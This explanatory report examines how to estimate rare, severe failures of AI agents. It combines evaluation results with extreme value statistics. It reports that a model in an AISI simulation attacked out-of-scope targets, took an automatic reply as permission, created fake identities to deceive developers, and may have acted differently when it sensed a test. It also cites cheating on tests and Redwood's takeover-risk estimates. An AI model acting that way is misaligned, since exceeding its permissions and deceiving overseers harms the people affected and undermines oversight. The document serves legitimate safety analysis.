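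After its July incident, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that put no live system at risk, again with the cyber filters off. The main outcome measured was whether a model completed a supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that other people install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

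This simulation is better evidence about capability than the July runs because it compares successive models on a clearly severe outcome. It measures how often that outcome occurs in one deliberately risky state. According to AISI, its main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks.

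### Long conversations

Conversation length could also affect safeguards. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), including in longer interactions. This claim compares two models, so it doesn't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Testing that would require making the same harmful request early in some conversations and late in others, then comparing how often the model refuses.

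Counting failures per conversation doesn't show whether safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply on every turn, about 1% of ten-turn conversations and 9.5% of hundred-turn conversations will contain at least one such reply, even though the safeguards haven't weakened. The longer conversations are still more dangerous for a user, so a company may want to limit them. But restarting the conversation makes each reply safer only if the chance of failure per turn rises with length.

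### Whether more capable systems fail worse

Some people expect more capable systems to fail less often but worse, because people trust them with more. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives the best argument that failures will get worse, though it doesn't claim that more capable systems make fewer ordinary mistakes. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, expects companies to use more capable systems more heavily, give them wider permissions and check less of their work. It also expects these systems to be more likely to deceive their developers and able to do more damage if they do.

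Redwood guesses how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort to reduce it. For AI that triples the pace of AI research and development, it guesses that the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The figure rises to 5% for AI that speeds up this work tenfold, and to 25% for AI that can fully automate it. Redwood calls the numbers very uncertain, and no measurements support them. They are mainly useful for showing how steeply someone who accepts the argument expects the risk to grow.

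The opposite view is that better training makes failures both rarer and less severe. The main evidence is OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misbehaviour, according to Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorised purchases or deleting data, in realistic office and browsing tasks.

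These results point in the opposite direction from AISI's simulation, although both compare the same two models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a further test that shows how much more capable Astra is at hacking.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyber task, filters off: runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
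| Simulated coding tasks: flags for more severe misbehaviour | (comparison) | about half as many |
| Jailbreak tests: cyber requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Hardened simulated network, filters off: successful break-ins | no runs | every completed run |

The break-ins in the last row were the assigned task, so they measure ability. Ability also affects the first row, because if two models attempted attacks equally often, the better hacker would complete more of them. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because AISI found that Astra also engaged more often in the surrounding misbehaviour, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers.

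The first two rows can both be correct because they describe different operating states. Astra may be better behaved in ordinary coding work and still more dangerous in a hard hacking task without filters. If a company used it almost entirely for ordinary coding, the overall average would hide the increased danger in the risky state. The comparison is inexact because one test counts completed attacks and the other counts flags, and OpenAI evaluated its own models. OpenAI also acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its results can show, so this problem affects both sides of the comparison.

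A very low failure rate in a developer's test may not carry over to other situations. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI tested Astra in a situation much like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, tempting it to cheat on hard problems, and it cheated in 0.0% of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the breach, said he did not find such sudden drops to near zero encouraging. Training on situations very similar to a test could lower the rate in that test without having much effect elsewhere. The refusal rates also don't measure how much harm a model does when it fails to refuse. A model that is better at hacking could do more damage in the 8.5% of cases it doesn't refuse than a weaker one does in 41%.

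Neither position is correct in general. Wang's counts are evidence against the idea that larger models make more severe errors on the same factual questions, at least among small and medium-sized open models. AISI's simulation is evidence against the idea that better training has made severe failures rarer in every state. None of the studies varied a model's capability and its permissions separately while recording losses, which would directly test Redwood's argument about trust.

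Both positions can also be partly right about the same system. In the invented agent service, suppose that a better model halves the failure rate on long tasks and that the severity of failures stays the same. With long tasks still at 5% of use, failures above 100 hours fall from 0.64 to 0.32 a month. The company then lets customers run more long tasks, which grow to 20% of use. It can now expect 1.28 of these failures a month, twice as many as with the old model, because customers run four times as many long tasks and each is half as likely to fail. The overall failure rate hardly changes, rising from 0.115% to 0.12%.

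## Estimating a tail from few severe failures

An analyst who studies one operating state, such as long tasks with a fixed set of permissions, usually has few severe failures on record and often none. Even with none, the analyst can use the number of runs without a severe failure to put an upper limit on the rate of such failures. If enough milder failures have been recorded, the analyst can also fit a curve to their losses and extend it to losses larger than any seen so far.

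### When a test finds no severe failure

Suppose that n independent runs in one state produce no severe failure. If each run has a chance p of failing severely, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 runs with no severe failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one severe failure, the 3 in the bound becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

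Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, for prompts like those in the test. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches 90%, the bound is 3/(0.9n).

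In the invented agent service, about 1 long task in 78,000 ends in a failure above 100 hours. To bring the upper bound on this failure rate down to that level, the company would need about 234,000 long tasks without such a failure, which is more than its customers submit in four months. At that rate, the agent has only a 5% chance of completing so many tasks without a severe failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the bound the company wants to show.

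### Rates too low to show by testing

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives the classic calculation. It considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

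Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to reach the same target. Agents on long tasks don't usually qualify, because a realistic test of a five-hour task may itself take hours. Running many copies at once shortens the testing time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

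*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with test results. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours. Much greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

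In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back after almost 20 years and write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the procedure for judging each output is reliable. For a language model, that procedure is the grader, and if it misses one severe failure in ten, a longer test won't fix that. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others have cited them for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

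### Using milder failures

The *peaks over threshold* method gets more out of the same record by using failures that are bad but not severe. The analyst picks a threshold u, keeps the failures with losses above it, and notes by how much each loss exceeds u. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain, the distribution of these excesses approaches one particular form as the threshold rises, under mild conditions. This is the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

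*chance that the excess is greater than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)*

The tail scale σ stretches or shrinks the excesses, and the tail shape ξ determines how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−x/σ).

The form follows from a consistency requirement. If the excesses settle into a stable pattern as the threshold rises, raising it a little further must leave the pattern the same except for its scale. The generalized Pareto distribution meets this requirement. To see why, raise the threshold by v and divide the chance of exceeding v + x by the chance of exceeding v:

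*(1 + ξ(v + x)/σ)^(−1/ξ) ÷ (1 + ξv/σ)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξx/(σ + ξv))^(−1/ξ)*

The result is the same formula with the same ξ and a new scale, σ + ξv. An analyst can therefore model the tail almost regardless of the shape of the rest of the distribution, provided the threshold is high enough, as *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) notes.

The table shows how strongly the tail depends on ξ. Every row has a scale of 3 hours and a threshold of zero, so the excess is the whole loss.

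| ξ | Kind of tail | Average loss | Chance that a failure exceeds 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Ends at 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 0 |
| 0 | Exponential | 3 hours | 3 in a million billion |
| 0.25 | Heavy | 4 hours | 0.013% |
| 0.5 | Heavy, infinite variance | 6 hours | 0.32% |
| 1 | Heavy, infinite mean | Infinite | 2.9% |

When ξ is negative, losses have a maximum at −σ/ξ. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is finite only if ξ is below 1/2. Real losses always have a ceiling, so no company will suffer an infinite average loss. But if ξ is 1 or more over the range of losses that matter, the average recorded loss tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, because one new failure can outweigh all the earlier ones. If ξ is between 1/2 and 1, the average settles, but slowly, and the usual formula for its margin of error doesn't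 work.

The invented agent service has σ = 3 hours and ξ = 0.5 for long tasks, which give the 0.32% in the first section. At a threshold of 100 hours, the scale is 3 + 0.5 × 100 = 53 hours and the average excess is 53/(1 − 0.5) = 106 hours. An engineer who has already spent 100 hours on a repair should expect to spend another 106. With an exponential tail, the expected remainder would be 3 hours however long the repair had already taken.

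An analyst could assume a value for ξ instead of estimating it. One forecasting method for language models assumes a Gumbel tail, for which ξ is zero ("Forecasting from a small evaluation to full deployment").

### Fitting the curve

The usual way to estimate σ and ξ is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the values that make the recorded excesses most probable. If ξ is above −1/2 and the number of exceedances n is large, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. Belzile and Davison warn that the estimates can be badly biased in small samples and suggest using at least about 20 exceedances. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) recounts a 1987 result that the calculation may not converge when there are few exceedances. Hydrologists often use weighted averages of the sorted data instead, because these work better in small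 samples.

The *Hill estimator* is a simpler alternative for heavy tails. If losses above u follow an exact power law, the chance that a loss exceeds y is (y/u)^(−1/ξ), and the logarithm of loss/u then has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. So the analyst takes the k largest losses, uses the next largest as u, and averages the logarithms:

*Hill estimate of ξ = average of ln(loss/u) over the k largest losses*

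Its standard error is about ξ/√k. At ξ = 0.5 that is a third of the maximum likelihood figure. However, every loss in the average is larger than u, so the estimate is always positive, and it can't reveal that a tail is thin. It is also biased if losses follow a power law only far out in the tail, as the generalized Pareto distribution does. In the invented service, where the true ξ is 0.5, the Hill estimate would average roughly the following:

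| Threshold | Expected failures above it, out of 200 | Average Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 147 | 1.48 |
| 10 hours | 28 | 0.68 |
| 100 hours | 0.64 | 0.52 |

An analyst who used the 1-hour threshold would wrongly conclude that the average loss is infinite. The bias nearly disappears at a 100-hour threshold, but almost no failures remain to average. Belzile and Davison found a similar problem in 139 years of summer rainfall data from Padua, Italy. The Hill estimates of ξ were much higher than the maximum likelihood estimates, and the once-in-a-century rainfall predicted from the Hill estimates kept rising as more data were included.

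### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, ordinary failures determine the shape of the fitted tail. Suppose most of an agent's failures are typing errors and a few are deleted databases. A curve fitted to all of them will mainly describe the typing errors, and extending it to 100 hours will give a meaningless answer. A threshold that is too high leaves too few failures to estimate the shape precisely. With a threshold of 10 hours, the invented company would keep about 28 of its 200 monthly failures on long tasks. The standard error of ξ would be 1.5/√28, or 0.28, giving a 95% range from about −0.06 to 1.06. That range includes both tails with a maximum and tails with an infinite mean.

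Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold. Two simple plots are a good place to start.

To make a *mean excess plot*, the analyst calculates the average excess above each of a series of possible thresholds and plots it against the threshold. Where the generalized Pareto distribution holds, the points lie roughly on a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for a heavy tail, is flat for an exponential one, and falls if losses have a maximum. In the invented service, the average excess is 6 hours at a threshold of zero, 16 at 10 hours and 26 at 20 hours. The analyst chooses the lowest threshold above which the line is straight.

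For a *stability plot*, the analyst refits the curve at each threshold and plots the estimates of ξ with their margins of error. Above a suitable threshold, the estimates should stay about the same. The scale σ grows with the threshold u, so the analyst plots σ − ξu instead, which should also stay constant.

Both plots can be hard to read because neighbouring points share most of their data, so a run of similar values may only reflect the same few failures. In the Padua data, the possible thresholds ranged from 13.6 mm of rain a day, with 663 exceedances, to 65.5 mm, with 17. The mean excess plot seemed to straighten out towards 50 mm, but an automatic version of the same method gave 13.6 mm. The choice of threshold hardly changed the predicted once-in-a-century rainfall, although it did change the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ.

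A company can also check whether its estimate of the chance that a failure exceeds 100 hours is stable across several thresholds. For each threshold u, it multiplies the share of failures above u by the chance that the excess is greater than 100 − u. If the results differ widely, it should report all of them, because a result from a single threshold would hide how much the estimate depends on that choice. In the study of factual errors in language models, for example, the relation between model size and tail slope reversed when the threshold changed.

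### How uncertain the result is

Suppose the invented company has recorded 200 failures on long tasks and has good reason to use a threshold of zero. Its estimates happen to be exactly right, at σ = 3 hours and ξ = 0.5. The estimated chance that a failure exceeds 100 hours is

*(1 + 0.5 × 100/3)^(−1/0.5) = 17.67^(−2) = 0.32%*

The standard error of ξ is 1.5/√200 = 0.106, which gives a 95% range from 0.29 to 0.71. If σ stays at 3 hours, the chance that one of these failures is severe is 0.03% at the lower value of ξ and 1.1% at the higher one. With 200 of them a month, the company could expect between one severe failure in about 17 months and about two a month.

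The scale σ is also uncertain, but including that uncertainty makes the range slightly narrower because the errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other. If the fitted ξ is too high, the fitted σ is usually too low, because the curve still has to match the bulk of the recorded losses. *Statistics of extreme ocean environments* (2018) handles this by working with ξ and the product σ(1 + ξ). Their errors are independent in large samples, so an analyst can vary the two quantities separately. In the example, the product is 4.5 hours, with a standard error of about 10%. Varying both quantities gives a 95% range of roughly 0.04% to 0.95%.

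A *profile likelihood* interval serves the same purpose without assuming that the errors follow a normal curve. For each possible value of the chance, the analyst finds the best-fitting σ and ξ that produce it. The interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, the cutoff used in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020).

There is about an even chance that none of the 200 failures exceeds 100 hours. If none does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. The fitted curve lowers the upper bound only to 0.95%, but it also gives a central estimate and a lower bound.

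Extending the curve further makes the range much wider. For failures above 1,000 hours, the same calculation gives a central estimate of about 1 in 28,000, with a range from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 2,700. Even that range assumes that the same curve holds at ten times the limit. It may not hold if, say, losses above 500 hours come mainly from leaked data and smaller ones from deleted files.

### Failures that happen together

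All these margins of error assume that failures are independent. Failures by agents in the same run often aren't, since one agent's mistake can mislead the next, and many agents can follow the same faulty instruction. For example, an analyst who counted the attack on Hugging Face as 700 failures instead of one would get a standard error that is far too small.

The traditional remedy in extreme value statistics is to group exceedances into clusters and keep only the largest in each. This suits floods, because a river's highest level largely determines the damage. For agents, the harms within one incident usually add up, so the incident's total loss is often a better measure. The analyst then applies the grouping rule chosen in advance, fits the curve to the incident totals, and counts incidents to get the rate.

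Clustering can widen the range. If the invented company's 200 failures came from 50 incidents, and the incident totals also had a ξ of 0.5, the standard error would double to 0.21. The 95% range for ξ would run from 0.08 to 0.92.

Clean results have the same problem, because tests often consist of variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the *design effect*:

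*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

In this formula, m is the average number of runs in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose 3,000 clean runs come from 100 templates with 30 variations each. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.9. The runs then provide about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.39%. Kaur cautions that putting this reduced number of runs into the standard formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

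If a human expert attacks a model with a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial needs a different tester or random seed and no information shared with the first. A company that reported the prompts as a hundred trials without a failure would be claiming an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate after only one trial.

### Borrowing loss data from other fields

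A company that has just launched an agent may not have even 20 failures to fit. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests borrowing a *lookalike distribution* from a comparable process and replacing it as real data come in. A company using AI warehouse picking robots, for example, could start with the failure record of older machines that did the same job without AI.

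Perrier's method also allows for failures that the older machines never had. With a small probability ε, the loss comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, and otherwise it comes from the borrowed one:

*chance of a loss above x = (1 − ε) × (borrowed chance) + ε × (heavy-tail chance)*

Experts first choose ε and the heavy tail's ξ, and analysts revise both as incidents accumulate. Alternatively, analysts can start with the distribution of the process the AI system replaces, then refit its parameters to new data and check whether its form still matches.

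However, the estimated chance of a severe failure depends almost entirely on the guessed part. Suppose a company borrows repair times from mistakes by human contractors, which practically never took more than 100 hours to fix. It adds a heavy tail with σ = 30 hours and ξ = 0.5, from which 14% of losses exceed 100 hours. The overall chance of a loss above 100 hours is then 0.14% if ε is 1% and 0.7% if ε is 5%. Thousands of contractor records would not narrow that range. New data will quickly correct the borrowed part of the distribution, but if ε is 1%, the company would need about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing even one from the heavy tail.

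In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised a more basic objection to borrowing evidence from similar software. Even a large sample of older products helps only if the new product belongs to the same population, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They add that a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and an observer has no other information, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8%. They consider even this estimate optimistic, because the new project is unlikely to be similar enough to the old ones.

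Both difficulties apply strongly to AI agents, which can make mistakes that neither older machines nor human contractors make. A contractor who deletes the wrong folder will probably notice before doing it again, while an agent may repeat the mistake in every customer's account within minutes. Borrowed data are still useful for planning, such as deciding how much money to set aside for repairs. A company that uses them should try several lookalikes and values of ε. It should also state how much of the result comes from its own failures, because if none of it does, the estimate of severe failures is an expert's guess.

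## Why the tail can move when the average moves

A fitted tail describes only the operating state that supplied the data. The *mean state*, which is the average level around which outcomes vary, such as the average loss per failure, may also differ between operating states. How a change in this average affects severe failures depends on what caused the change. In the invented agent service, failures on long tasks take 6 hours to repair on average. The table compares three changes that would each raise this average to 7.5 hours.

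| Invented example: reason for the higher average | Failures over 10 hours | Over 100 hours | Over 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every repair takes 1.5 hours longer | × 1.2 | × 1.03 | × 1.003 |
| Every repair takes 25% longer (σ rises from 3 to 3.75) | × 1.3 | × 1.5 | × 1.6 |
| The tail thins out more slowly (ξ rises from 0.5 to 0.6) | × 1.1 | × 2.0 | × 4.1 |

The third change has the smallest effect at 10 hours, where the company has plenty of data, and the largest at 1,000 hours, where it probably has none. Knowing the mechanism behind a change therefore helps an analyst judge how far to trust the average. The section "Testing whether the tail depends on the state" covers the statistical tests.

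### A shift of the whole distribution

The simplest mechanism adds the same amount d to every outcome. The chance of exceeding a limit L is then the old chance of exceeding L − d. For a normal distribution with a limit 4 standard deviations above the mean, a shift of half a standard deviation raises this chance about sevenfold, from 0.0032% to 0.023%.

The multiplier is so large because a normal curve's tail shrinks proportionally faster the further out it goes. At a higher limit, the multiplier would be even larger. With an exponential tail, a shift of d multiplies exceedances by e^(d/σ) at every limit. With a power-law tail, the multiplier approaches 1 as the limit rises, as in the first row of the table.

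*Need for Caution in Interpreting Extreme Weather Statistics* (Sardeshmukh, Compo and Penland, 2015) compares a normal distribution with a skewed, heavy-tailed one typical of daily weather. Moving the mean by one standard deviation makes events beyond 4 standard deviations 43 times as common in the normal distribution, but only three times as common in the skewed one. Before the shift, such events had a 0.34% chance in the skewed distribution, about a hundred times their chance in the normal one. An analyst who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would treat a single extreme event as strong evidence of a shift.

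A pure shift raises the median and the 99th percentile by the same number of hours. A new approval step that delays every repair by an hour would have this effect. Nobody appears to have published loss records for AI agents that show such a shift, so for now it is only a possibility.

### A spread that grows with the average

Outcomes can also become more variable. If the standard deviation of a normal distribution grows by 25% and the mean stays the same, a limit that was 4 standard deviations from the mean is now 3.2 away. Outcomes then exceed the limit about 22 times as often, a much larger increase than the half-deviation shift causes.

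The mean and the spread can also move in opposite directions. For changes that preserve the shape of a distribution, Sardeshmukh and colleagues give an index whose sign shows whether exceedances of a high limit L become more or less common:

*index = (change in mean)/σ₀ + (L − μ₀)/σ₀ × (change in σ)/σ₀*

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation while the spread shrinks by 25%. At a limit of 4 standard deviations the index is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, so the two effects cancel. At 6 standard deviations it is −0.5, so the most extreme outcomes become rarer even though the average is worse.

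In many systems, though, the spread rises with the mean. *Taylor's law*, named after the British ecologist Lionel Roy Taylor, describes the relationship:

*variance = a × mean^b, or log(variance) = log(a) + b × log(mean)*

Doubling the mean doubles the standard deviation if b is 2, but raises it by only 41% if b is 1. *Taylor's power law* (Xu, 2015) reports that researchers have confirmed the law for thousands of species and for some quantities outside biology.

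The running costs of AI agents follow a similar pattern. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compares the spread of dollar costs with the average cost across coding-agent settings. On logarithmic axes the slope is 1.08, with a correlation of 0.95, so a setting with twice the average cost has about 2.1 times the spread. If the spread is a standard deviation, this corresponds to a b of about 2.2. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which covers eight models with four runs per problem, also finds that costs vary most between runs on the most expensive problems.

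These results are about money spent on computing, and it is unknown whether the harm from failures follows the same law. However, Hägele and colleagues found that answers scatter more when reasoning gets longer, which makes it plausible that long tasks have a wider range of outcomes.

When every loss grows by the same percentage, the median and the 99th percentile also grow by that percentage. This is a safer sign of such growth than variance rising with the mean across batches. A batch that happens to include one huge loss will have both a high mean and a high variance, so variance can rise with the mean even if all the batches came from the same state.

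### Damage that multiplies

Damage can also grow out of earlier damage. Suppose an agent maintains a customer database that already contains some of its own mistakes. At each step it may copy wrong entries into further records, or a check may find and remove some of them. If X(t) is the damage after step t, then

*X(t+1) = A × X(t) + B*

Here A is a random factor, above 1 when the damage spreads and below 1 when it shrinks, and B is the new damage from that step.

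Suppose damage has a 1 in 4 chance of doubling at each step, and otherwise a check removes all of it. After n doublings, the damage is 2ⁿ times its original size. The chance of n doublings in a row is 1/4ⁿ, which is one divided by the square of that multiple. A loss ten times larger is therefore roughly a hundred times rarer. This is a power law, even though no step more than doubles the damage.

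The mathematician Harry Kesten proved a general version in 1973. *Stable limits for sums of dependent infinite variance random variables* (2009) gives the exact conditions. The main ones are that the average of log A is negative, so that damage tends to shrink, and that some positive number κ solves

*E[A^κ] = 1*

where E stands for the average. The chance of damage above x then approaches c × x^(−κ) for some constant c. In the doubling example, 2^κ/4 = 1 gives κ = 2. The tail shape ξ of the previous section is 1/κ.

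If A has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal, with log-mean m and log-variance v, then

*E[A^κ] = e^(κm + κ²v/2), which equals 1 when κ = −2m/v*

With m = −0.1 and v = 0.1, κ is 2 and the damage shrinks by about 10% in a typical step. If checks weaken and m rises to −0.05, the damage still shrinks by about 5% in a typical step, but κ falls to 1 and the long-run mean is infinite. A loss ten times larger is then only ten times rarer, instead of a hundred times rarer.

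Short tests can miss this change because damage takes time to build up. Suppose each step adds damage that takes an average of one hour to repair. After 10 steps, the expected damage is 8 hours with the stronger checks and 10 hours with the weaker ones. After 100 steps, it is 20 hours with the stronger checks and 100 hours with the weaker ones.

The exponent depends on A and not on B, as *Speculation and Power Law* (2016) points out. Reducing new mistakes still helps but leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. If a developer halves B, every loss halves, so losses above a high limit become a quarter as frequent when κ is 2, but only half as frequent when κ is 1. Better checks lower A, which makes the tail thinner.

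This kind of damage changes more from step to step when there is already a lot of it. Extreme values also come in clusters, even if the underlying noise has light tails, according to *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition* (2013). An analyst can check for both signs if the log records outstanding damage after every step.

#### The example of climate science

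*Reconciling non-Gaussian Climate Statistics with Linear Dynamics* (Sardeshmukh and Sura, 2008) compares a related model with real climate data. In the model, x is how far the weather departs from normal, and three influences change it: a pull back towards normal, noise of constant size, and noise multiplied by (Ex + g). The constant E sets how quickly the noise grows with x, and g makes the noise stronger on one side, so that extremes are more common in one direction.

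The model predicts power-law tails and an excess kurtosis greater than 1.5 times the square of the skewness. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution, and skewness measures asymmetry. Daily measurements of rotation in the upper atmosphere from the northern winters of 1970 to 1999 fit the kurtosis prediction apart from a small offset. A simulation of 1,200 winters showed the same pattern, and its power-law tails extended to about seven standard deviations.

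For failure losses, satisfying this inequality doesn't prove that noise depends on the state. Lognormal distributions also satisfy it, and an exponential distribution lies exactly on the boundary, with K = 6 and S = 2. The test is also unreliable if ξ is 1/4 or more, as it is in the invented agent service, because the true kurtosis is then infinite and the largest few losses would determine any value calculated from a sample.

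The climate model also shows that a tail can become much more dangerous while ξ stays the same. Sardeshmukh and colleagues derive

*ξ = E²/(2 + E²)*

and find that a small shift in the mean changes g but not E. In their example, which has a ξ of about 0.16, a shift of one standard deviation raises the chance of exceeding the 4-deviation limit from 0.34% to 2.65%, almost eight times. The shift alone would have tripled it, and the rest comes from the wider, more skewed distribution. In the database example, by contrast, the weaker checks changed the multiplier A itself, so ξ doubled from 0.5 to 1. A constant ξ is therefore no proof that the tail is unaffected by the state.

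A power law also doesn't have to continue forever. *Robustness of Estimators of Long-Range Dependence and Self-Similarity under non-Gaussianity* (2011) describes a climate model with stronger damping of large departures, in which the tail follows a power law over a certain range and then falls exponentially. Damage by an agent could follow the same pattern if customers notice large losses and stop the agent.

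#### Evidence from AI agents

Some language models make more errors after they have already made some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when this share was higher. This affected larger models too, but not models that reason before answering.

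*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests models on more realistic tasks. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If tasks about four times as long were each equivalent to four independent short ones, it would complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it completed 22%. The study attributes such gaps to errors that persist from one step to the next. Persistence alone can't explain them, because it concentrates errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. Either the steps in longer tasks must be harder or the error rate must rise during a task. Not every model shows this gap. Across all ten models, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation gives about 34%.

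Both studies measured how often models fail, but estimating κ requires measuring how quickly damage grows after a failure, which nobody appears to have done for an AI agent. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) shows that multiplicative noise produces heavy tails in a model's parameters during training with a common method. Kesten's result is still an analogy when applied to harm in use.

### Differences that nobody recorded

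A mixture of thin-tailed distributions can look heavy-tailed. Suppose each customer's repair times are exponential, but some customers have much better backups than others and the company doesn't record which. For a customer with rate λ, repairs take 1/λ hours on average, and the chance that a repair takes more than x hours is e^(−λx).

Now suppose that λ varies from failure to failure according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with shape α and rate β. To get the overall chance of a repair above x hours, the analyst averages e^(−λx) over this distribution:

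*∫ e^(−λx) × β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)/Γ(α) dλ = β^α/(β + x)^α = (1 + x/β)^(−α)*

The two exponentials in the integral combine into e^(−(β+x)λ), which gives another gamma distribution with rate β + x. The result is a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α and σ = β/α. If α is 2 and β is 6 hours, then ξ = 0.5 and σ = 3 hours. These are the values in the invented agent service, so all of its heavy tail could come from unrecorded differences between customers.

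In that case, only about 0.7% of failures would happen to customers whose repairs take more than 50 hours on average, but these customers would account for 63% of failures above 100 hours. If the company's next thousand customers had backups as poor as theirs, severe failures would become far more common even if the agent did not change. To find such a mixture, an analyst can group the failures by a suspected variable. If the tail within each group is clearly lighter than the overall tail, the variable probably explains part of the overall tail's heaviness.

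*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this mechanism in language models that attempt the same mathematics problem many times. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But the average of this chance over 128 problems fell only as a power law, because p was extremely small for a few of them. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99.

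Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires enough problems with p close to zero. In a separate test of resistance to adversarial prompts, Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard cases and showed no power law. This is good evidence that hidden mixtures create power laws in AI data, although the power law here is in the number of attempts, not the size of a loss.

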